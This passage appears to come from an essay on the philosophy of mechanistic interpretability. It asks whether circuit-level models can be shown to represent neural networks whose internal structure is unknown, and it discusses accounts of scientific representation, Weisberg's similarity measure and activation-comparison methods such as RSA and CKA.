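# Can a mechanistic model be shown to represent a neural network whose true structure is unknown?

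## Mechanistic models and the missing ground truth

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. An automated training process adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs are good enough. When the trained network runs, each layer turns one list of numbers into another, and these intermediate numbers are the network's activations. Engineers choose the number of layers, how the units connect and what the training process rewards, but they do not design the way the finished network solves its task, and in most cases they do not know what it is.

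In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define the field as the study of a network's internal computations, meaning its activations and the weights that produce them, in relation to its behaviour. Researchers use this study to build a mechanistic model, which is a simplified account of the parts inside the network and how they produce its outputs.

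CLIP, an image network from 2021, shows why people would want a mechanistic model. It would classify an apple as a phone if someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on the apple. Ordinary reliability testing had not predicted this. Researchers then found neurons inside the network that were sensitive to both images and text, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict. The philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024) use this case in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* to argue that safety requires knowing how a network works as a whole, since nobody can test every input.

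### Parts and tools

Most current language systems are transformers, a design in which every token (a word or piece of a word) has its own running list of numbers, the residual stream. Attention heads move information from one token's position to another's. Blocks called MLPs transform the information at each position separately. Both kinds of component add their results to the stream, so that, leaving out a rescaling step,

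stream after a layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output.

The stream at any depth is therefore the starting input plus everything the components have added so far, and researchers can ask what each one contributed.

Researchers have mostly moved from studying single neurons to studying features, because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that researchers take to represent something, such as a language or a refusal to answer. Barez and colleagues require more than a correlation. A feature's activation should predict the presence of its concept, and changing the activation should change the related behaviour. They also warn that a direction that steers a network towards or away from refusing may be only one of the ways the network encodes refusal, or only part of how it does so.

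To find features in bulk, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that rewrites an activation vector h as

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

where the φs are directions from a large learned dictionary and nearly all the αs are zero on any one input. The hope is that each direction will turn out to mean one recognisable thing. The rewriting loses information, sometimes a lot of it. In a 2024 experiment researchers fed GPT-4 the reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million entries in place of its own activations, and its text prediction fell to the level of a network trained with a tenth of the computing power, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) report in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. A copy of a network in which such approximations stand in for some of the original parts is a replacement model. It is easier to read than the original and does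 not behave in quite the same way.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components or features, along with the connections between them, that a researcher thinks is responsible for some behaviour. Researchers find and test circuits mainly through two kinds of experiment. In an ablation, the researcher removes a component's activation, for instance by setting it to zero, and observes how the output changes. In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the network on one input, replaces a component's activation with the one it has on another input, and observes the output. Suppose the network is completing "the capital of France is", and the researcher replaces the activation at one site with the one from "the capital of Italy is". If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, that site carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. Sharkey and colleagues note that the swap gives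 no information about what the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

### What a mechanistic model claims

Take the induction circuit, a pair of attention heads that helps a transformer continue patterns it has already met. If a text has mentioned Ada Lovelace and the word "Ada" comes up again, the circuit makes "Lovelace" a likely next word. The usual account of it makes three claims of increasing strength:

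- These two heads matter for the behaviour.
- The output of the earlier head feeds the later one.
- The earlier head marks each token with the token before it, and the later head uses the marks to find the previous "Ada" and copy what came after.

These claims need different evidence, but it is easy to move from one to the next without noticing. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats the steps between them as separate inferences, because an experiment can show that a component is causally relevant and still fit several accounts of what the component does.

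Even a component's relevance is hard to establish. When researchers ablate attention heads, later components partly compensate, by an amount that varies from input to input. A small effect may therefore mean that the head does little, or that other components took over. *Position* (2026), a paper on the unstated assumptions behind causal claims in the field, points out that the effect of a swapped activation can travel along parallel pathways or normally dormant ones. A large effect therefore does not show that the researcher has found the only route, or the whole circuit.

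A common test of the claim about connections is to ablate everything outside the proposed circuit and check that the behaviour survives. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats the search for a minimal working subset of the network as the first phase of the research, and interpreting what that subset computes as a second phase with its own difficulties. This division is sensible because a circuit can pass the ablation test while the researcher has no idea, or the wrong idea, of what its parts are doing.

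Most people want claims about function from a mechanistic model, and these claims take the most work to support. Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers first state the operation they think a component performs, then use it to predict where and when an intervention should have an effect, which later quantities should change, and which should stay the same. But Sharkey and colleagues, most of whom work in the field, complain that researchers have commonly treated hypotheses as conclusions, and they list interpretations that looked convincing and later proved false.

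### What nobody has a record of

The natural way to check a mechanistic model would be to compare it with the network's true structure, but for most networks that structure is unknown, even though researchers have complete data on them. They can read every weight, record every activation on any input, change any weight or activation, and rerun the network from the same starting point as often as they like.

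*Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists first among the advantages of studying artificial networks that a researcher can record every neuron's response to as many stimuli as desired, whereas brain recordings cover only some neurons. A brain's physical parts and wiring are also partly unknown, so a neuroscientist has to work out the hardware and its organisation together. The parts and connections of an artificial network are already known. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) call these networks "closed and controlled systems", without the unobserved causes that usually complicate causal inference. They see the remaining difficulty as finding high-level causal regularities among low-level details that are observable but mostly irrelevant.

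The weights record a network's mechanism in the sense that they determine everything it will do, but they don't label the quantities a mechanistic model describes, such as "the sum of the first two numbers". They are like a compiled program whose source code is lost. The machine instructions remain, but the programmer's variables and functions are gone. Unlike the program, a trained network never had a written source that someone might still find.

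Interpretability is said to lack ground truth because researchers have no independent record of how a network trained in the ordinary way is organised, at the level mechanistic models describe, against which to check those models. They do have such a record for small networks whose weights they set by hand or compile from a known program. They also cannot assume that a network solves a problem the way a person would. For example, a small transformer trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face) learned a method built on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect.

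Complete access to a neural network does not remove the problem of interpretation, as an example from neuroscience shows. If experimenters briefly silence a certain song region in a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing breaks down at once. If they destroy the region permanently, the singing suffers for a while and then recovers. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing also disrupts the circuits downstream, so someone who had done only the first experiment would have overestimated what the region itself contributes. An ablation in an artificial network can be misread in the same way.

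A more radical worry is that a network has no single correct organisation for a model to record. Sparse autoencoders give some reason for this worry, because the number and coarseness of the features they yield depend on the experimenter's settings, and there is no principled way to choose between the results. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) question whether a network has one true decomposition. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which level is the real one, and Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. They may well be right about the choice of level, but it does not follow that any two accounts of the same part at the same level are equally good.

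### Two things called representation

The word "represent" has two uses in this literature, and both can occur in the same paragraph.

In one use of the word "represent", a state inside a network represents something. Williams and colleagues give the philosophers' definition, in which a representation is a component inside a system whose function is to carry information about things outside the system, and so to drive appropriate behaviour. Philosophers call the internal state the vehicle and what it is about the content. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* shows that interpretability researchers often conflate the two by calling both "features". In some well-known papers, a feature is a direction in activation space in one sentence and a dog's snout in another. Philosophers of mind have long disagreed about which properties of a vehicle determine its content, and the question is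 still open.

In the other use, a scientific model represents its target, as a map represents a city or a set of equations represents the weather. Here the researcher's diagram, pseudocode or causal graph represents the network. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) uses "represent" and "representation" in both senses within a few pages, describing components of a network that separately represent three numbers and an account that is a more faithful representation of the network.

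The two relations are connected, since a mechanistic model often consists of claims about what internal states stand for. But an internal state may carry content that no researcher has described, or that a researcher's model gets wrong. Whether a mechanistic model represents its network is a question about the researcher's account, and internal representations matter to that question only as part of what the account describes.

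### Three numbers

A small example from Geiger and colleagues illustrates most of the difficulty. A network receives three whole numbers x, y and z, each from 0 to 9, and always returns their sum. It contains a site L, which might be a group of neurons or a direction in the activations. Two researchers propose mechanistic models of the network.

Hypothesis A: L carries x + y, and the network then adds z.

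Hypothesis B: L carries y + z, and the network then adds x.

Given the input (1, 2, 3), L carries 3 if A is right and 5 if B is right, but the output is 6 in both cases. The same holds for every input, because (x + y) + z = x + (y + z). The researchers can test all thousand possible inputs and find no error, but they will then have collected all the behavioural data without learning whether A or B is right.

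Examining the network's internals does not immediately show whether A or B is correct. L matters under both hypotheses, so if ablating it makes the sums go wrong, that result fits either one. The wiring may not decide the question either, because in a fully connected network L receives something from all three inputs whatever it computes. Researchers might also train a probe, a simple classifier or regression that tries to read a given quantity from the activations. But if L holds x, y and z separately, one probe can recover x + y and another can recover y + z just as well, even if the network uses neither sum to reach its answer. Interchange interventions do better, because A and B predict different outputs when L's activation is replaced with the one it has on a different input.

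The same problem arises with trained networks. Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, an early language network, to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without error, but they still had to investigate how it did so. Their candidates for the intermediate step included x + y, y + z and x + z. They note that infinitely many algorithms fit any input-output task, because one can always add useless steps. Ruling out B would therefore not establish A.

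A and B describe the same site at the same level of description but disagree about what L carries, so at most one of them can be right, even though researchers are free to choose between decompositions. The researchers have every weight, activation and output, but no documentation of what L is for. What evidence would show that A, and not B, represents the network?

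## Representing a network and representing it accurately

Suppose hypothesis A is right and L carries x + y. Hypothesis B is then wrong, but it is still about this network, and about site L in particular. "Does this model represent the network?" can therefore mean either "Is it a model of this network at all?" (aboutness) or "Does it get the network right?" (accuracy).

Philosophers of science often conflate representing something with representing it accurately. Callender and Cohen, in *There Is No Special Problem About Scientific Representation*, cite a colleague who takes the central problem to be both what makes models represent and how we identify a correct representation. They separate what they call the constitution question, what makes a model represent its target, from the normative question of whether the model is any good. The normative question arises only once there is a representation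 to judge.

### What an account of representation has to allow

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) lists five conditions that an account of scientific representation should meet, and three of them are directly relevant to mechanistic models.

Representation goes in only one direction. A photograph can represent the cracks in an aeroplane's wing, but the wing does not represent the photograph. The same is true of a circuit diagram and the network it represents.

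An account must also leave room for misrepresentation. Thomson's model of the atom was inaccurate, but it was still a model of the atom.

A scientific model must also support surrogative reasoning, which means that people can draw conclusions about the target by reasoning about the model. A researcher can infer from hypothesis A that changing z alone should leave the quantity at L unchanged, and then test this in the network. Under hypothesis B, changing x alone should leave that quantity unchanged.

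The other two conditions concern the use of mathematics and models of things that do not exist, such as the ether.

### Why a match cannot be the definition

The simplest proposal is that a model represents whatever it is similar to. The philosopher Nelson Goodman objected that similarity is reflexive (everything is similar to itself) and, as usually understood, symmetric (if A is similar to B, then B is similar to A), while representation is neither. For example, if an engineer copies a network's weights to a second disk, the two copies match number for number, but neither is a model of the other or of itself. Some later writers have developed versions of similarity that are not symmetric, but the problem with reflexivity remains.

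Similarity is also too easy to find, since any two things are alike in some respect. Even similarity in the relevant respects and to the relevant degree isn't enough for representation. In an example from Hilary Putnam, an ant crawling over sand happens to leave a trail that looks like Winston Churchill, but the ant has never seen Churchill and has not drawn him. Similarly, if a student who has never heard of the three-number network writes a short program that adds two numbers and then a third, the program may match the network as well as hypothesis A does, but it is not yet a model of the network.

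Isomorphism is a stricter kind of match. Two structures are isomorphic if their objects can be paired one to one so that a relation holds among objects in the first exactly when the corresponding relation holds among their partners in the second. Isomorphism rules out loose resemblances, but it is also reflexive and symmetric. Weaker mappings need not be symmetric, but they are still reflexive.

Isomorphism also doesn't pick out a single target. A pendulum and a certain kind of electric circuit share the same mathematical structure, so a model isomorphic to one is isomorphic to the other. If two laboratories each trained a network that added x and y first, hypothesis A could match both equally well, and the match would not determine which network it represented. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if representation were only isomorphism, Riemann would have discovered general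 relativity, because mathematicians studied non-Euclidean geometries long before Einstein used them.

The most important objection for interpretability is that defining representation as matching makes misrepresentation impossible. A model that failed to match its target would not represent it at all, so Hypothesis B would not even count as a mistaken account of the network. Mauricio Suárez raised this objection against both similarity and isomorphism accounts of representation.

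In *Scientific Representation*, Suárez (2003) distinguishes the means of representation from its constituents, which are what make something a representation. He argues that similarity and isomorphism are common means but not constituents, so he does not conclude that matching is irrelevant. He thinks his opponents go wrong by trying to define representation without mentioning what scientists intend or what they want the model for.

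Defenders of similarity can repair their view by including the scientists who use the model. In Ronald Giere's version, agents use a model to represent part of the world for some purpose, and they hypothesize that the two are similar in certain respects. Their use of the model determines which of the two represents the other, and misrepresentation is possible because the hypothesis can be false. Defenders of isomorphism can make the same repair. But in both cases, the agents and their intentions then explain why the model is about its target, while similarity or isomorphism serves as a standard of accuracy or marks one style of representing among several. This is useful for mechanistic models because Michael Weisberg's measure of similarity and other philosophers' partial isomorphisms could still be used to judge how good such a model is, even though they fail as definitions of what it is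 about.

### How little aboutness costs

Philosophers divide accounts of representation into substantive and deflationary ones. On a substantive account, some objective relation between model and target explains why reasoning about the model can teach us about the target. Kieval writes in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* that most defenders of substantive accounts now accept that the model's users help fix this relation, but still use it to explain the model's success. Deflationary accounts, such as Suárez's, don't rely on such a relation. They tie representation to the practice of drawing and justifying inferences, and their defenders see no need to look for anything deeper.

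The line between substantive and deflationary accounts is not fixed. Kieval counts Giere's later work as substantive, while the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* classifies agent-based versions of similarity and isomorphism as deflationary and pragmatic accounts. For mechanistic models, the label matters less than what each account requires for a model to be about its target.

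Callender and Cohen require very little for one thing to represent another. In their view, most representations get their content from more basic ones, usually thoughts. Their example is Paul Revere, who agreed with a friend that one lantern in a Boston belfry would mean the British were coming by land and two would mean by sea. The lanterns looked nothing like an army, but they represented its route because the two men had agreed that they would. By the same reasoning, a salt shaker can represent Madagascar if someone at the dinner table says so. Explaining how thoughts represent is hard, but once philosophers have done that, other cases of representation need very little further explanation.

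Resemblance can still make a model convenient. An upturned right hand is a good map of Michigan because the shapes are alike. A left hand could also represent Michigan, but it would be a poor choice. Callender and Cohen treat similarity, isomorphism and the power to generate inferences as practical aids that do not make something a representation.

The obvious complaint is that nobody can learn anything about Madagascar from the salt shaker, because stipulating that the shaker represents the island provides no way to reason from one to the other. Callender and Cohen reply that whether something represents is a separate question from whether it is useful. The philosopher Quentin Ruyant reports that critics have also faulted them for not distinguishing symbols from representations that convey knowledge, and for leaving out the communal side of representation. He thinks they could avoid both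 criticisms by more faithfully following Paul Grice's theory of meaning, on which they draw.

The complaint about the salt shaker does apply to mechanistic models. If a researcher said that a flowchart represented GPT-2 without saying what any box stood for, nobody could test the flowchart or use it. A mechanistic model needs an assignment, a statement of which component stands for which variable and on which inputs. Representing a network therefore takes a little more than Callender and Cohen suggest, but an assignment can be written in a paragraph. The researcher who proposes hypothesis B supplies one by saying that the activation at L stands for y + z, and needs no evidence to do so.

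### What validation is evidence for

These points suggest an argument about what researchers are doing when they validate a mechanistic model:

- A mechanistic model is about a network because researchers use it as a model of that network and say which of its parts stand for which components.
- They can do this with a wrong model as easily as with a right one, so a wrong circuit is still a circuit model of this network.
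- Ablations and interchange interventions are therefore evidence about whether the model is accurate, and about whether anyone has warrant (good enough reason) to believe it. They do not decide whether it is about the network.

The claim about use and assignment needs a qualification, because an assignment can fail to refer to anything. Suppose a researcher's model includes "the component that detects sarcasm", but no component of the network does that. Like a model of the ether, this part of the model has no real target. If the researcher had instead said that a particular attention head detects sarcasm, the head would exist but the claim about it would be false. Researchers can mostly avoid this problem by identifying parts by location (a layer, a head, a direction in the activations) and treating claims about their function as hypotheses to test.

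Researchers can also test the wrong network by mistake, for example by loading an earlier saved version of the weights and running every experiment on it. The results could look excellent, but they would be evidence about a different network. Researchers therefore need to check that their model is about the intended network, though these checks are mostly clerical, such as confirming which file they loaded.

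Researchers can refute a wrong circuit, which is the best support for the claim that it still represents the network. An experiment showing that L ignores z counts against hypothesis B only because B includes a claim about L. No experiment on the network could count against a model that was not about the network. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (Duede, 2023) states the general principle that every misrepresentation is a representation, because there is something it represents badly. Likewise, if Revere's friend had hung one lantern when the British were coming by sea, the signal would have been false, but it would still have been about the British.

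The conclusion follows, but a model can be accurate without anyone having good reason to believe it. A researcher who chose between A and B by tossing a coin, for example, might happen to choose the accurate one. The ease of making a model about a network also makes it harder to justify believing the model. When hypothesis B fails at L, its author can say that some other site stands for y + z and try again, repeating this through thousands of directions. Each attempt is a legitimate model with a definite assignment, but a success at the end of a long search is weaker evidence than the same success at a site named beforehand, unless the researcher allows for the number of attempts.

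Some philosophers would reject the claim that a wrong circuit still represents the network. Steven French, as Callender and Cohen read him, holds that a model must be at least partially isomorphic to its target to represent it. A defender of this position can use the salt shaker example to argue that the requirement is needed. If a supposed model has nothing in common with a network, nobody can learn about the network from it, and it is a representation in name only. On this view, validation does bear on whether the model represents the network, because researchers find the match through experiments.

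Hypothesis B is a good test of this reply. B is wrong about what L carries, but right that L matters, that L combines two of the inputs and that the network adds the remaining one afterwards. B would meet a modest requirement of partial match, and so would represent the network while being wrong on the one point in dispute. A requirement strict enough to exclude B would bring back Suárez's objection, because a model could then hardly be wrong about anything important and still be a model. The reply is strongest against models that are wrong almost everywhere, such as a chess program's flowchart offered as an account of the adding network. People may reasonably disagree about whether that flowchart represents the network badly or not at all, but the same experiments would count against it in either case, and no one should rely on it.

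So anyone who wants to show that a mechanistic model represents its network, in a sense worth showing, needs evidence that the model is accurate.

### Whether networks represent the world

Philosophers are also debating whether neural networks represent their targets in the world, such as whether a network trained to recognise skin cancer represents the disease, or one trained to forecast the weather represents the weather. That debate uses nearly the same words, but in it the network is the model rather than the target.

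Florian Boge argues that a network's internal structure lacks the conceptual richness that people would need to reason from its parts to features of the world. Michael Tamir and Elay Shech raise a related worry about a well-known melanoma classifier. Its designers resized every photograph to 299 by 299 pixels, so the data it learned from was unlike both the original photographs and moles on skin. Tamir and Shech suggest that such a loss of similarity can make a network represent the phenomenon less well.

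Sullivan answers in *Do ML models represent their targets?* that this worry assumes the similarity view. A colour-inverted photograph of Barack Obama looks less like him than an ordinary one, but anyone who knows about the inversion can draw the same conclusions from both. She compares networks to toy models such as Thomas Schelling's checkerboard, on which pieces move if too few of their neighbours are like them. No city works that way, but with the right interpretation the board supports the modest claim that weak preferences about neighbours can make cities susceptible to segregation. A network may represent its target in a similar way, though Sullivan grants that in some cases nobody may know the right interpretation.

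Duede takes a position between these. He counts a network as a representation of its target because its inputs and outputs stand for measured quantities. But he finds no good reason to believe that its hidden units correspond to individual aspects of the target, whereas nearly all the terms of a simple linear regression do. He thinks a trained network is at most like a highly idealised scientific model.

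Kieval thinks Sullivan still assumes that people interpret a network as they would a toy model, by dividing it into parts and treating the parts as standing for features of the target. In ordinary practice, people who apply a generic, off-the-shelf network to a scientific problem just read off its prediction and infer that the world is as predicted. Defenders of substantive accounts must therefore deny that such a network represents its target. Deflationists can accept that it does only by broadening the idea of surrogative reasoning so far that it risks becoming trivial. Kieval allows for exceptions when designers build theory into a network. For example, the designers of AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, required its estimates of the distances between amino acids to obey the triangle inequality, as real distances do.

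Kieval also considers whether interpretability could supply the missing assignments, and answers that its methods are "directed at the wrong target". Probes and activation swaps help to explain the network, but that alone does not provide a usable representation of proteins or tumours. This is a fair complaint if the aim is to learn about proteins or tumours, but the network is the right target for someone who wants to learn about the network itself. Kieval's own analysis then supports mechanistic models, because the activity he finds missing from generic network modelling is routine in interpretability. For example, a researcher who says that one head marks each token with its predecessor, and that a later head uses the mark, has divided a model into parts and assigned each to a part of its target.

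A mechanistic model can therefore represent a network even if Boge is right and the network represents nothing in the world. An engineer can draw an accurate diagram of a washing machine, which itself represents nothing. Boge's doubts would affect only a mechanistic model's claims about what internal states stand for. Even in those claims, interpretability researchers usually mean "represent" in what Duede calls the functional sense, not in the sense in which a scientific model represents its target.

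### From an accurate model of the network to the world

People nevertheless confuse the two targets. Duede describes a materials-science study of a network that predicted the formation enthalpy of materials, a measure of the energy involved in forming them. The researchers looked at the network's activations and reported that the first layer grouped chemical elements by their place in the periodic table, while later layers had more to do with interactions between elements. They took this to show that networks can learn essential domain knowledge. Duede objects that they assumed, rather than showed, that the layers had such contents at all.

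Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, explain why the slide would be a mistake even if the account of the network were perfect. They describe a chain with three members:

phenomenon ← network ← explanation

Each arrow means that the item on the right approximates the item on the left. The network is reliable if its predictions match what happens in the world, and the explanation is faithful if it matches the network. Oh and Jin argue that, however reliable the network and however faithful the explanation, they do not justify a claim about how the phenomenon itself works, and they explicitly include circuit-level accounts. A scientist learns more from a circuit than from a list of important inputs, but only about the network.

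Their simplest case comes from a 2021 study of networks trained to detect Covid-19 from chest X-rays. The networks did well on held-out data, but saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output, picked out some regions that were not signs of disease. These included the markers that radiographers use to label left and right. The researchers confirmed that the markers affected the output by swapping those of a positive and a negative image, which shifted the output much more than swapping random patches of the same size. The positive and negative images had come from different sources, so features that identified the source also helped predict the diagnosis. At new hospitals the networks lost about half their performance. The explanation was accurate about the networks, but anyone who read it as an account of Covid-19 would have learned something false.

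Testing at new hospitals exposed this shortcut, but it would not expose every shortcut. If radiographers positioned sick patients differently in every population that anyone could test, a network that relied on posture and one that relied on signs of disease would make identical predictions on all the available data. A sick patient positioned like a healthy one could distinguish the two networks. Because no such patient would turn up naturally, researchers would have to create the case, for instance by editing an image, and to do that they would already need to know something about the disease.

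Oh and Jin then consider a case without shortcuts. Two networks agree with the phenomenon on every possible input, but one has an internal structure like the phenomenon's and the other has a quite different structure. Both are perfectly reliable, and each can have a perfectly faithful explanation. A scientist with the first network would arrive at a true belief about the phenomenon, but only by luck, since her evidence would have looked just as good with the second. The argument is convincing because checking reliability and faithfulness doesn't involve the phenomenon's structure. Oh and Jin allow that a faithful explanation can suggest hypotheses about the phenomenon, provided that scientists have outside evidence to support them.

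The two networks in this last case produce the same outputs but differ inside, as do a network that fits hypothesis A and one that fits hypothesis B. But someone studying a network has an advantage over someone studying a disease. She can change the activation at L whenever she likes, so she can construct the case that decides between the hypotheses without waiting for it to occur or knowing the answer in advance.

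## Similarity

Similarity could be the standard for judging whether a mechanistic model of a network is accurate, even though it does not make the model about that network. Giere proposed in 1988 that a good scientific model resembles its target in certain respects and to certain degrees. Background theory and the scientist's interests presumably determine which respects and degrees matter. For hypothesis A, the respects might be the quantity at L and the order of the two additions, and the degree might be how closely the activation at L follows x + y over the thousand possible inputs.

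Giere's restriction of similarity to certain respects answers Goodman's complaint that anything resembles anything else in some respect. For example, whether a red square is more like a green square or a red circle depends on whether colour or shape matters. Goodman also complained that "similar" only labels an unknown relation, which nobody had defined in simpler terms. Giere's wording doesn't answer this second complaint, because it gives no way to combine several resemblances and differences into an overall judgement of similarity.

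### Weisberg's score

Weisberg (2012), in *Getting Serious About Similarity*, tries to supply the missing definition. He starts from the work of the psychologist Amos Tversky, who explained people's judgements of similarity by the features two things share and the features only one of them has. Tversky's subjects thought North Korea more similar to China than China was to North Korea, so his formula can give different weights to the features that only the first thing has and those that only the second has. Weisberg adapts it to a model m and its target t:

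S(m, t) = shared / (shared + extra + missed)

shared = θ·f(Mₐ ∩ Tₐ) + ρ·f(Mₘ ∩ Tₘ)

extra = α·f(Mₐ − Tₐ) + β·f(Mₘ − Tₘ)

missed = γ·f(Tₐ − Mₐ) + δ·f(Tₘ − Mₘ)

The terms are as follows:

- M and T are the features that the model and the target have, out of a feature set D that the scientist has chosen for the comparison.
- The subscript a marks attributes, which are properties and patterns of behaviour. The subscript m marks mechanisms, the rules that generate them.
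- M ∩ T contains the features both have, M − T those only the model has, and T − M those only the target has.
- f is a weighting function, which gives the importance of a set of features. The simplest choice is to count them.
- The Greek letters are weights that set how much each kind of match or mismatch matters for the purpose at hand.

The score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that model and target are identical as far as D goes.

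The weights can vary with the kind of modelling. Schelling's checkerboard was a "how-possibly" model, meant to find some mechanism that would produce segregation. For this purpose Weisberg keeps only the terms for shared attributes and extra attributes. If the attributes of the adding network are its thousand outputs, hypotheses A and B both score a perfect 1 with these weights. Choosing between them requires giving weight to the mechanism terms.

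Now suppose that a mechanistic model and a network share 6 features, that 1 feature is only in the mechanistic model, and that 3 are only in the network. With equal weights the score is

6 / (6 + 1 + 3) = 6/10.

A researcher who doesn't mind omissions can set γ and δ to zero, which raises the score to 6/7. But suppose the network has 30 features that the mechanistic model leaves out, and nobody has noticed most of them. With equal weights, the score is then 6/37, or about 0.16, even though the mechanistic model and its six correct claims haven't changed.

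A researcher can find the 6 and the 1 by testing the mechanistic model's claims one at a time. To find the 3 or the 30, she would need a list of the network's own features at the level the mechanistic model describes, which she does not have. Setting γ and δ to zero makes the score computable, but the score then measures only the share of claims that are right, so a mechanistic model that made only one claim, and a true one, would score 1.

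Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues give a good defence of ignoring omissions in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*. They argue that every model leaves things out, so a model has to be accurate only about the features that its users attribute to the target. For instance, nobody who models the visual system with an artificial network believes that a brain region has as many neurons as a layer has units. By this standard, an account of the induction circuit can ignore nearly everything else in a transformer. However, researchers often attribute completeness to a circuit as well. If they say that the circuit's two heads are how the network continues repeated patterns, they also imply that no other route contributes much, and their claim is false if they have missed one that does.

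The counts also depend on how the researcher divides the network and the mechanistic model into features. If she splits each of the six shared features into two, the score rises from 6/10 to 12/16, although neither the network nor the model has changed. Weisberg accepts that scientists must divide model and target into parts before measuring similarity, and he relies on context and established practice to guide them. Interpretability has little established practice for this, since researchers still disagree about how many features a sparse autoencoder ought to find.

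### What counts as a shared feature

Wendy Parker made several objections to the formula, and Weisberg (2015), in *Biology and Philosophy symposium on Simulation and Similarity*, replied to each. She suspected him of conflating three projects: explaining why successful models succeed, describing how models generally relate to their targets, and explaining how scientists judge similarity. Weisberg answered that his account addresses all three. The distinction between these projects matters for mechanistic models because researchers could agree on the features, the weights and a high score for a circuit that failed to predict the result of an intervention. The formula might explain their agreement, but that agreement would not make the circuit accurate.

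Parker also finds it odd to build similarity, which comes in degrees, out of features that two things either share or do not. The Bay Model, a scale model of San Francisco Bay, has nearly the same Froude number (a quantity that describes how water flows) as the real bay. Parker finds it more natural to call the two numbers similar than to say that the model and the bay share the feature of having a Froude number within 0.1 of the bay's. Weisberg replies that features can be ranges, and that any measured number already represents a range.

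Another objection is that a model's errors can cancel. Parker imagines a modeller who wants to predict a quantity C, and whose model underestimates one contribution to C but overestimates another by enough to make up for it. The modeller then can't weigh each feature separately. Weisberg's main reply is that the weight belongs on C, since the two contributions matter only as means to it. Someone with a mechanistic model can't use this reply, because they want to get the intermediate quantities right. Hypothesis B, for example, leaves x out of the quantity at L and adds it back afterwards, so its two mistakes cancel and every sum is correct. Weisberg also allows researchers to treat closely connected features as a single compound feature. This works better here, because B gets the compound feature "what L carries and what the network adds next" wrong.

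Khosrowi (2018), in *Getting Serious about Shared Features*, asks what it means to share a feature. If it means having exactly the same feature, almost every successful model scores badly, because almost every model idealises. If it means having sufficiently similar features, the account explains similarity in terms of similarity. If it means having sufficiently close values, which is roughly Weisberg's answer, the account still needs a standard for how close is close enough. Closeness also makes little sense for features that are not quantities, including many mechanisms.

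Scientists can sometimes use background theory to set the threshold. Engineers who test a model aeroplane in a wind tunnel know how closely its shape must match the real aeroplane's. But economists who simulate a financial market have no theory of how accurately they must set the traders' learning speed. Khosrowi points out that to set the threshold, they would need some of the understanding they hoped to get from the model. Weisberg could say that some threshold is correct even if nobody knows it. Khosrowi answers that this would conflict with Weisberg's aim that the score reflect judgements scientists can actually make. And if "close enough" means close enough for the model to succeed, sharing features no longer explains the success.

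Interpretability researchers start in the same position as the economists, but they can run experiments that the economists can't. If the activation at L follows x + y closely but not exactly, a researcher can push it further from x + y in small steps and see when the network's answer changes. She can find a tolerance for L this way without a prior theory of the network, but she can't learn which other sites to examine.

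Khosrowi's own proposal lets a model share different features with its target in different ways. Some features would have to be identical, others close, and others alike in structure. This suits a mechanistic model, which may specify an exact whole number, an approximate activation and a pattern of connections. The researcher would still need a list of the network's features to count those the model had missed.

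In *Holistic Modeling*, Fang (2017) objects to Weisberg's account by pointing to maximum likelihood estimation, which scientists often use to judge whether a model is similar enough to its target. It scores a model by how probable the model makes the observed data, so it doesn't require a list of features. Researchers who compare neural networks also tend to avoid such lists, and instead record activations and compute a single number.

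### Comparing patterns of activation

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) came from neuroscience, where researchers use it to compare artificial networks with brains. It avoids having to match units with neurons by comparing relations between inputs. Grujičić (2024), in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, describes two steps:

1. For each system, record the pattern of activation that each input produces. Then measure how dissimilar every pair of patterns is, and put the results in a table with a row and a column for each input.
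2. Compare the two systems' tables, usually by correlating them.

If each system responds similarly to a cat and a dog but very differently to a house, their tables will look alike even if one system has a thousand units and the other a million.

The researcher has to choose a measure of dissimilarity for the first step, and common measures can rank the same patterns differently. Suppose that three units respond to an orange with (1, 2, 3), to a pear with (2, 4, 6) and to a house with (2, 1, 3). One popular measure is 1 minus the correlation between two patterns, which puts the orange at a distance of 0 from the pear and 0.5 from the house. By straight-line (Euclidean) distance, the orange is closer to the house (about 1.4) than to the pear (about 3.7).

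Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Simon Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019, is a related measure. Let X be a table of activations from one system, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and let Y be the same for the other system. After subtracting each column's average,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of all the entries. The score is 0 when no column of X has any correlation with any column of Y. It is 1 when the two sets of activations have the same geometry, apart from overall size.

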